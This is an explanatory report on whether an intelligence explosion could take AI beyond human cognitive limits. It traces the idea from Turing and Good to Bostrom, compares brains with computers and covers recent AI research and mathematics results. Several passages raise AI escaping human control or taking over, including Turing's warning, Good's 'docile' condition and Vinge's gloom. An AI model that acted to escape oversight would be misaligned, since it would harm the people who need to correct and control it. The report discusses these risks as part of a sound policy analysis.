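# The intelligence explosion: could technology soon exceed the cognitive limits of Homo sapiens?

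## What is an intelligence explosion, and where does the idea come from?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves faster and faster because AI systems do the work of improving it. Progress that would otherwise take years would take months or less. Most accounts end with superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some authors use the term only for growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the looser meaning is more common. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the late 1950s and named it in 1965.

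The plain version goes like this. Every machine so far has come from human minds. If people build a machine that is better than they are at building machines, that machine can build a better one, the better one can build a better one again, and before long the people who started the process are far behind. That story contains four claims:

1. Human ability is not the maximum. Minds much more capable than any human's are physically possible.
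2. Machines can pass human ability. People can actually build such a mind out of computers.
3. Machines that do AI research create a feedback loop. Better systems do better research, and the research produces better systems.
4. The loop would be fast, taking months or a few years and not many decades.

Someone can accept that better minds are possible but doubt that anyone will ever build one, or expect one to be built but doubt that rapid improvement will follow. The claim about speed needs particular care, because feedback loops are common in technology. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that better computer chips already power the tools that engineers use to design the next chips. Nobody calls that an explosion, but the paper suggests that AI might differ because of how much of the work the machines would do.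 As AI systems replace people on more research tasks, each advance speeds up a larger share of the process.

The probabilities also multiply, so someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only about 41%. All four could be true whether the result is good or bad.

### From Turing's radio talks to Bostrom

Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies the modern computer, said on BBC radio that he expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) was a talk for a discussion programme named The '51 Society. He expected machines to advance quickly because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another warning from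 Turing in 1951: "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do". Even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps by cutting the power at strategic moments, Turing thought that the species should "feel greatly humbled". Neither passage describes a runaway process, because Turing does not have the machines build their successors.

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician, came closer to that. In work he began in the late 1940s, he proposed that automata have a critical level of complexity. An automaton below that level can only build things simpler than itself, but one above it can build something more complex, and a chain of such constructions "can become explosive". *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes this work at length. Von Neumann was trying to understand how living things reproduce and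 evolve, but Good's argument has the same structure.

People more often cite a different remark. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his late friend about how accelerating technology seemed to be leading towards an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's one-sentence paraphrase is about technology in general and doesn't mention AI.

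Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In December 1958 he gave a lecture at IBM, printed the following year as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), in which he imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. He thought an "explosion" would clearly follow, and that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He also expected very little warning, because he thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near the critical size. In fact, AI systems became useful to very large numbers of people while they still had obvious gaps in their abilities.

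The most widely quoted version came a few years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and would leave human intelligence far behind. "Unquestionably" is a strong word, because the ability to design a better machine does not determine how much better it will be or how long the design will take. People still dispute the inference.

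Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The paper does not explain how to make a machine docile. Good still favoured building one, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on doing so early. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million Keyneses, although he admitted that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value could be negative.

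Good also answered an objection from the British scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if someone could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He gave no calculation to support this. He was in effect assuming that machines face no special obstacle at the human level, and his case for an explosion depends on that assumption or something close to it.

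Then there is the forecast. Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His IBM lecture had given 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, for a really useful artificial brain, which works out at somewhere between 1972 and 1989. The century ended without anything like the machine he had in mind. This leaves his conditional argument alone, since that concerns what happens once the machine exists, but it shows how little the argument can tell anyone about dates. Good did much better on what the machine would look like. He expected a very large artificial neural network, taught partly by positive and negative reinforcement, with high linguistic ability. (He also suggested connecting the artificial neurons by microminiature radio transmitters.)

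*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) brought the idea to a wider audience. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four possible routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He also gave a reason to expect rapid progress. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can test ideas in their heads instead of trying them out in the world. Machines that ran such tests much faster still would outpace humans in the same way.

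Vinge was gloomier than Good about control. He thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He complained that Good had not pursued the disturbing consequences, which is a little unfair, since Good had written about extermination in 1959. Vinge also described what would happen if the loop failed. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware.

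In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, written for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) described what he named "seed AI". A seed AI only has to understand and rewrite its own design well enough to begin a series of improvements, including improvements to its ability to improve. This differs substantially from Good's account, in which a machine had to beat every human at every intellectual task before the explosion began. A seed AI initially needs to be good only at AI design and can learn other skills later. The modern argument mostly takes Yudkowsky's starting point.

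The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom drew much of this together in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which treated speed as an open question. In his scheme, a system's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Once the AI contributes much of that effort itself, the effort grows with the AI's ability, and the pace of improvement depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the effort. He sorted possible "takeoffs", the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, by how long they would take.

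### How developers make and improve an AI model

Good and Vinge wrote about hypothetical machines. The argument is now about large language models, and it depends on a few facts about how companies build them.

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer gives the network an enormous amount of text and has it predict each next word fragment. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to make the correct fragments more probable. Over trillions of fragments, the network acquires grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning ability. A large training run can take three months or more.

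In the next stage, post-training, developers train the network further on examples of good answers, judgments of which answer is better, and problems that a program can check. For the checkable problems, the model makes many attempts, the program grades them, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Chan and colleagues credit this method with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. The developer then runs the finished model to do work, which engineers call inference. A company can run as many copies of the model as its chips allow, which is one large difference between AI and human researchers.

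Each new model is the product of a long series of experiments. Researchers think of a better network design, data mixture or training recipe, try it on a small model, and check whether the gain holds on a somewhat larger one before using it in an expensive full-sized run. In the feedback loop, "AI research" means having the ideas, writing the code, preparing the data, running the experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what goes into the next model. It does not include designing or manufacturing chips.

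AI development uses computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute is used to produce finished models, experimental compute to run research trials, and inference compute to run existing models. All three draw on the same supply of chips. An AI system that does research runs on inference compute, but its experiments need experimental compute. So a company could run a hundred times as many AI researchers and still be unable to run a hundred times as many experiments.

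Progress can come from more and better hardware or from better software, which includes data, algorithms, code and working methods. Most current discussion concerns a software intelligence explosion, driven by better software on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues give two reasons for starting with software: AI systems are quickly getting better at AI research, and a company can use an improved system for further research almost at once, while new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

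Two measures of AI ability recur in the debate. The first is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a skilled human needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the model would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. These lengths are in human time, and the model may finish in minutes. As a rough guide to the change, Chan and colleagues say that in 2023 the best systems could complete only AI research tasks that take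 a human expert seconds, but by 2026 they were completing ones that take hours to days.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. A single benchmark, or standard set of test problems, is of little use for comparing models that fail or pass almost all of it, so Epoch combines many benchmarks. It estimates a capability number for every model and a difficulty number for every benchmark together, so that a model's expected score depends on the gap between the two. Because some models have been tested on both old, easy benchmarks and new, hard ones, Epoch can put the benchmarks on a common scale and compare systems released years apart. The scale has no natural unit, so a gain of ten points does not correspond to any particular amount of useful work.

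### "Recursive self-improvement" and "singularity"

Companies disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. According to *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press article published by Fortune, some include any case where AI helps make better models, while others include only AI that does the job fully autonomously. No AI has yet met the stricter definition, but AI has helped make better models for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

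*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) draws a different distinction, between weak and strong self-improvement, which Zhang and colleagues adopt. A weakly self-improving system gets better within a fixed method, with shrinking gains, while a strongly self-improving one also gets better at improving. Zhang and colleagues place virtually all current self-improving language models in the weak class, and they report that most of these models' self-improvement loops level off quickly without an outside signal to correct them.

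This report uses "intelligence explosion" broadly to mean that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones, with or without human involvement. Whether people remain involved matters a great deal for safety, but it does not determine speed, since progress can accelerate with people in the loop or stall without them. The stronger outcome, called self-sustaining acceleration, is AI progress that keeps speeding up without any increase in human researchers or computing hardware.

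"Singularity" is a less clear term than "intelligence explosion" because people use it for different claims. LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, repeats Yudkowsky's division of the term's users into three schools. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's school observes that information technology in general advances exponentially. Vinge's school holds that nobody can predict what happens after minds greater than human ones appear. Good's school uses the word for the feedback loop. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, computers could go on getting cheaper at an exponential rate for decades without any AI designing its successor. Zhang and colleagues use "singularity" for the end state, "intelligence explosion" for the process that leads there, and "recursive self-improvement" for the mechanism. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk,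 notes that people who work on AI alignment no longer use the term "singularity" much.

### From philosophy to company plans

Until AI systems began to do AI research, the idea applied to no existing machine, and it was left to philosophers and novelists. By 2026 these systems wrote most of the code at the companies that build them, and the leading companies had made automating the rest of the work an explicit goal. In September OpenAI announced that it had developed an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks. Chan and colleagues published their paper the same month. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural-network research, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that an intelligence explosion is a real enough possibility that governments should prepare for it, partly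 because it could begin out of public sight, since companies use their newest systems internally first, and partly because it would move faster than ordinary policymaking. They want governments to require companies to report how far they have automated their research, to develop ways to slow an intelligence explosion, and to plan for its consequences. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) adds that Chan and colleagues consider it far from certain, and that shortages of compute, diminishing returns, tasks that resist automation or slow training runs could each prevent it.

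## Has human intelligence been a fixed ceiling?

Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by comparison with the cleverest human, which treats human ability as a fixed mark. Human brains have changed little since the last Ice Age, but in that time people have gone from making stone tools to building particle accelerators. It matters for the rest of the argument whether the people themselves improved or the way they live and work together did.

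### When the brain reached its modern form

Brains rarely fossilise, but the inside of a skull keeps a rough impression of the brain it held. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, used CT scans to make virtual casts from 20 *Homo sapiens* skulls of different periods. Human brains reached modern size before modern shape. The oldest skulls, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old and held brains of around 1,400 millilitres, according to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018). That is within the range of people alive today.

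Brain shape took much longer to become modern. Early braincases were long, more like a Neanderthal's, and slowly became rounder as the parietal area and the cerebellum bulged outward. The parietal area takes part in planning, attention and working memory, and the cerebellum helps with movement, language and social thinking. Neubauer and colleagues found that shape reached the modern range between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

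The change overlaps with the first archaeological signs of fully modern behaviour, but twenty skulls spread over 300,000 years can't establish that people became clever when their brains became round. *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture* also cautions that skull casts are evidence about anatomy, and only indirectly about thinking.

Anthropologists disagree about whether brains have shrunk since then. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) fitted a line with several bends to 985 skull volumes covering ten million years. In their fit, volume began to drop about 3,000 years ago, fifty times faster than it had once grown. They suggested that people could manage with smaller brains because groups now stored knowledge and made decisions together, somewhat as ant colonies do.

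Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that more than half of the skulls came from the last 100 years, and only 23 from the critical period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. When they averaged the *Homo sapiens* skulls by century, counting each century equally however many skulls it had, the drop disappeared. DeSilva and colleagues replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that this method gives a single odd skull far too much weight. With a corrected sample, they estimated an average of 1,458 millilitres before 11,700 years ago and a later reduction of 100 to 150 millilitres.

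The case for some shrinkage looks stronger, because researchers working with separate collections have reported it for almost 90 years. The date and the cause are much less certain. In *Why Have Our Brains Started to Shrink?*, Stringer attributes part of the shrinkage to smaller bodies, while DeSilva and colleagues cite an estimate that smaller bodies explain only about 22 millilitres of it. The dispute matters less to the question of a ceiling than it might seem, because neither side thinks brains have grown.

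### What holds a single brain back

The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses around a fifth of the body's energy at rest, roughly 20 watts. Much of that energy goes into sending signals. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report that communication between neurons in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation does. A nerve fibre's energy use also rises with the square of its transmission rate, so a fibre that carries twice as much per second uses four times as much energy. Neurons in the cortex typically fire only a few times a second, and even the fastest nerves carry signals at little more than 100 metres per second.

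Big brains are also hard to give birth to. According to *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain*, a human's brain grows from about 400 millilitres at birth to about 1,350 in adulthood, and a chimpanzee's from about 145 to 385. So a human is born with about 30% of its adult brain volume and a chimpanzee with about 38%. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue that as brains evolved to be larger, pregnancy became shorter and childhood longer because large brains need many calories and make birth difficult. Parents then have to feed and teach a child for many years before it can do much for itself.

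Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for about seven items. Experts work around this limit by packing more into each item. A chess master sees a familiar arrangement of pieces as one item, where a beginner sees six or seven.

Then there is speed. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, surveyed the better part of a century of measurements of how fast people take in and act on information, and found a typical rate of about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

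$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{second}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{second}}$$

Other activities have rates fairly close to this. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and speech and reading run at roughly 28 to 45 bits per second. The colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit more than a billion bits per second, so the brain discards all but about one part in 100 million. Zheng and Meister add that people can follow only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider continuations one after another, although examining a hundred at once would give them a huge advantage.

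The 10-bit figure counts only information that changes the outcome of a task, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, so it ignores how hard the typist hits each key. Xie and Alanwar describe an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think that the unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei still called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). The rate also doesn't measure how good a thought is. Someone who works for a month on a one-line answer has produced almost no bits, but that line may be more valuable than everything the typist ever copied. The rate does limit how quickly a person can take in evidence and how quickly anyone else can learn what they concluded.

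This counts against one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, a very close link between people and computers. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink is meant to provide a faster connection between the brain and machines. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through it at about 10 bits per second, and that he could use a telephone instead.

The length of a life also limits how much a person can learn. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Someone who read at the average speed of 238 words a minute, eight hours a day for 50 years, would get through about 2 billion words. When they die, whatever they haven't passed on is lost, because nobody can copy a trained brain. As Xie and Alanwar point out, two brains share no memory, so knowledge has to leave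 one as speech, writing or some other movement and enter the other through the senses. Reciting 4 gigabytes at speaking pace would take about 25 years without a break. A teacher passes on a small part of what they know over several years, then has to start again with the next student.

### Bostrom's selection argument

Most of these limits, such as the width of the pelvis, come from the human body and its history rather than from the nature of intelligence. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a well-known argument against the idea that evolution had pushed intelligence about as far as it would go.

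Natural selection is slow compared with the development of a technological civilisation. The first species clever enough to start one will therefore have cities and computers long before natural selection can make it much cleverer. Humans are the first such species on Earth, so they are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have done it. It would be a strange coincidence if they were also the most intelligent species possible.

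The fossil dates allow a rough test. Farming began about 12,000 years ago. If the ability to start a civilisation arrived with the modern brain shape, at the latest date of 35,000 years ago, the wait was about 23,000 years. If it arrived with modern brain size, the wait was about 288,000 years, which is more than 11,000 generations. DeSilva and colleagues' 2021 analysis has brain volume growing by 0.19 per million years, on a base-10 logarithmic scale, for most of the last 1.5 million years. At that pace, the two waits would have multiplied volume by

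$$10^{0.19 \times 0.023} \approx 1.01 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10^{0.19 \times 0.288} \approx 1.13$$

That is growth of 1% or 13%, but the fossils show no upward trend over either period. Volume is a crude measure of ability, but by this measure Bostrom was right that evolution had little time to overshoot.

The wait is also a problem for him, because if people had brains good enough for civilisation and went tens of thousands of years without starting one, they must have lacked something else. One possibility is a suitable climate. People in several parts of the world took up farming separately within a few thousand years of the end of the Ice Age, and their brains are very unlikely to have all improved at the same time. But nobody farmed during an earlier warm period, about 125,000 years ago. By Neubauer and colleagues' dates, *Homo sapiens* had a modern brain size by then but probably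 not yet a modern brain shape, so comparing the two periods can't show whether biology or culture made the difference. Neanderthals don't settle the question either. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives their average brain volume as 1,415 millilitres, so a large brain wasn't enough, but nobody knows what they would have done with another 40,000 years.

If a lack of people or accumulated skill delayed civilisation, the minimum individual ability it requires might be some way below the human level, and humans would be further above that minimum than Bostrom thought. A slightly less intelligent species might have developed civilisation too, given more time.

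The argument also has a logical gap, because humans could be near the minimum without being far below the maximum if the two are close together. It gives good reason to think that the human level isn't a natural upper limit, but much less evidence of how far intelligence could exceed that level. That depends on what brains and machines can physically do.

### Same brains, rising ability

Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that people are clever because they share information in networks and pass it down the generations. They reject what they call "the myth of the heroic brain", the idea that people are clever because each has a powerful computer in their head, and would object that the discussion so far has been about the wrong thing. They even think the extra 56 billion neurons that human ancestors gained over about 2 million years were mainly for learning from others and teaching them, not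 for solving problems alone.

A good deal of evidence supports this account. Different people have often made the same invention or discovery independently, such as calculus, the telephone and natural selection, which suggests that the ideas they drew on were already in circulation. Mathematical models of cultural evolution predict that larger populations will have more new ideas and lose fewer old skills by accident. They also predict that connections between people help only up to a point, because when everyone is connected to everyone else, an early solution can crowd out a better one. Henrich and Muthukrishna's example is the electric car, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 and then largely vanished for a century after Ford's Model T.

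Winkler and colleagues combined American patents with census records from 1880 to 1940. Counties with more people produced more patents per person, and this effect was larger in counties with more diverse surnames, a rough measure of cultural variety. People with the same surname patented more when they lived in a more diverse county, which makes it harder to attribute the pattern to some families being more inventive. Ambitious people may still have moved to the more diverse places. The researchers tried to account for this by looking at immigration that happened for unrelated reasons, such as where a railway company had laid its tracks.

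Culture also changes what one person can do alone. The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no exact number words. Xie and Alanwar report that the Pirahã can match large sets of objects one to one without mistakes, but fail when they have to remember the quantity. A child who learns to count acquires a mental tool that no individual invented.

The Flynn effect may be a large example of the same thing. In many countries, average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. Taken literally, this means the average person of 1900 would score around 70 today, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability, which is absurd. Genes can't change that quickly, so test scores don't measure a fixed biological quantity. Better nutrition and longer schooling probably contributed to the rise, and Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue in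 *Innovation in the collective brain* that their theory helps to explain it. Scores have since levelled off or fallen in some countries.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, *Science*, March 2026) applies this view to AI. It argues that each earlier "intelligence explosion" came from a new kind of social organisation rather than from better individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand the economy they helped to run. The paper therefore calls the picture of one giant mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong".

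This is a serious objection to any history in which human intelligence stood still until computers arrived. Brains didn't improve during the last 10,000 years, so better brains can't explain the progress made in that time. But better brains could still make a difference. Similarly, if a road has had the same speed limit for decades and now carries ten times as much traffic, the limit didn't cause the increase, but raising it might still shorten journeys. Chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from one another, but they have no writing or law. A collective brain needs members above a certain level of intelligence, and the historical record contains no test of what happens when its members become much more intelligent.

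Evans and colleagues also expect an intelligence explosion, but they disagree with Good about its form. They think the next one will involve billions of people and hundreds of billions of AI agents, and that it has in some sense begun. If innovation depends on the number of connected minds, being able to make more minds cheaply is a reason to expect faster progress. Evans and colleagues also report that some AI models reason through something like an argument between several points of view, and that encouraging these internal debates makes the answers more accurate. If one machine can reason from several points of view in this way, the contrast between a single mind and a society matters less for machines than for people.

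### Could one person understand anything?

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, denies that individual understanding has a ceiling. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers". A simple computer can run any program that a complicated one can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks explanation works similarly. Once a mind can create and criticise explanations in general, it can eventually understand anything that anyone can explain. A machine might think faster or remember more, but people could make up the difference with computers and notes. In his view, no machine could have ideas that humans are inherently unable to grasp, as dogs are unable to grasp algebra.

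He might be right, and mathematics offers some support. Xie and Alanwar describe a study of Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics in which each new definition builds on earlier ones. As the layers pile up, definitions written out in full grow exponentially longer, but definitions that use the names of earlier ones stay about the same length, which lets mathematicians fit an enormous structure into seven slots of working memory.

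But the condition "given enough time and memory" ignores large differences in speed. A person who carried out one simple step of a program every second, for eight hours a day over 50 years, would complete about 525 million steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in under a second. The person could not replace the laptop in practice, even though both are equally universal. Deutsch can answer that running a program is drudgery that people should leave to machines, and that understanding why it works takes far fewer steps. That is true when a short explanation exists, but nobody has shown that one always does, or that people would find it in time to use it.

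The outcome of this argument hardly matters for the intelligence explosion. Even if people could understand every discovery a machine made, they might need a year to study each one. If the machine made ten a day, people would fall behind just as surely as if they couldn't understand the discoveries at all.

### Where the ceiling is

So the evidence supports a ceiling on individual minds, in speed, working memory, lifespan and the ability to pass on what they know. That ceiling has stayed roughly the same for at least 35,000 years. There is no sign of a similar ceiling on what groups achieve.

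Individual limits still slow groups down. A team of 10 people contains 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 1,000 contains 499,500, with each pair limited to the speed of speech. Institutions help by making most of those conversations unnecessary, which is why the Sumerian scribe could do his job without understanding the economy. But somebody still has to read the reports, and each new expert still takes twenty years or more to raise and educate. A group's progress depends on how many people it has, how well they are connected and how fast each of them can learn. Since the Ice Age, people have enormously increased the size of their groups and the connections within them, but they have had much less success in speeding up individual learning.

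## Can machines go beyond human ability, and how much room is there?

Engineers can copy a computer program in seconds and speed it up by buying better chips, but they can't do either with a brain. This is the main reason to think machines could pass human ability by a wide margin, although copying a program is of little use unless the program is good at something.

### Brains and computers compared

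In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list the advantages that digital minds have over biological ones and stress that these advantages grow as computers improve. Most of the 14 authors work at Google DeepMind.

A modern chip performs more than a billion steps a second, while a neuron in the cortex typically fires only a few times. This comparison overstates the chip's advantage, because billions of neurons work at once and a language model needs billions of operations to produce a single word. Machines are still much faster at whole tasks such as reading, though by a smaller margin. An average reader needs more than five hours to read an 80,000-word book, while current language models can process several books in seconds.

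A computer can also be much bigger than a brain. The fastest nerves need about 1.5 milliseconds to carry a signal 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain. Light in a glass fibre covers 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could send messages from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

Machines' most important advantage is probably that they can be copied. A person would need 25 years to recite 4 gigabytes, but an ordinary 10-gigabit link in a data centre transfers that much in just over three seconds. The copy has everything the original had learned and can start work at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems do AI research at expert level, if running costs are similar to today's, a single leading developer would have enough compute for the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands these companies employ now.

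Copies of a model can also pool what they learn. During training, thousands of chips each process a different batch of text, average their weight adjustments and apply the average to every copy. Developers can also save a model, change it, test it and restore the saved version if the change made it worse. So far this editing is crude, because developers can read all of a model's weights but don't know what most of them do.

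Today's systems therefore already have most of these advantages to some degree. They also have weaknesses that people don't, such as very long tasks, robust planning and continual learning (learning from experience after training ends), according to Genewein and colleagues. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, thinks slow communication has helped people by forcing them to build rich internal models of the world and of other minds. A machine with fast input and output might never need to build them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing seems to give AI systems some of these abstractions, but they aren't sure it gives them enough.

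### Chess and Go

Game-playing programs have a long enough history to show whether anything special happens at the human level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the first complete chess program, from 1957, an Elo rating of about 800, the strength of a human beginner. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but the first program to reach a rating that no human has ever matched was Rybka, with 2902 in 2006. Programs had taken 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. By 2020 the best program was rated 3558.

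On the Elo scale, a player who leads by *d* points has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The highest chess rating a human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The best program of 2020 was rated 676 points higher, which gives it an expected score of 98% against Carlsen at his peak.

Chess programs gained about 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until 2020. Progress didn't slow at the human level, as it should have if that level were a natural barrier. However, the early ratings are rough, and ratings from games between programs no longer match human ratings, which is why the engine tester Stefan Pohl calls his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo.

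The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning, so steady gains in points are exponential gains in odds. Whether chess programs have improved steadily or explosively therefore depends partly on the scale used, but a sudden slowdown at the human level would show up on both.

Go followed a similar course. Programs played better than human beginners by 1987 (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*) and better than anyone by 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Five months later, a version that had learned only by playing against itself won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke.

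Human Go professionals began to play better after AlphaGo. The writer Karlsson notes that the average quality of their moves had hardly changed between 1950 and the mid-2010s, and it had seemed that people had reached the limit of the game. The plateau actually reflected the limit of what players had managed to teach one another, and they could still find better moves.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

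Games have fixed rules and a definite winner, so superhuman play might not carry over to anything else. Mathematics is much richer, and people have worked on its famous problems for a long time.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the prime numbers follow their average spacing. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of Riemann's hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a day volunteers confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and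 that several independent checking programs accept the proof.

In October OpenAI released more than 370 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for a wide range of optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than the standard methods do is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no fast method to exist. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", and she found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI.

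The third result concerns multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers, called matrices. The school method takes about *n*³ steps, and since the late 1960s people had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 9/4, and a second proof in November showed that no method can have a lower exponent. For tables with 10,000 rows, this means roughly a billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. Those factors can be large enough to make such methods useless in practice. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) was more shocked by the proof that 9/4 is the limit than by the number itself, because he had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the central open problem of his field.

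The Riemann proof was the joint work of Claude and a very good mathematician, Alpöge, who guided it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises press coverage reporting that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Either way, machines have now done things that human mathematicians had tried and failed to do.

Machines have not done everything that mathematicians do. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not whether the question was worth asking or whether anyone will understand the answer. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein has been writing a readable account, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, it was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

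### Can a system that learns from people surpass them?

The Unique Games proof seems to contain an idea that was new to everybody. That is evidence against the common objection that a language model learns to predict human writing, so at best it will write as well as the humans did. Even if the objection were right, a model could outdo any one person by combining what millions of them know, although it would have no ideas that were new to everybody.

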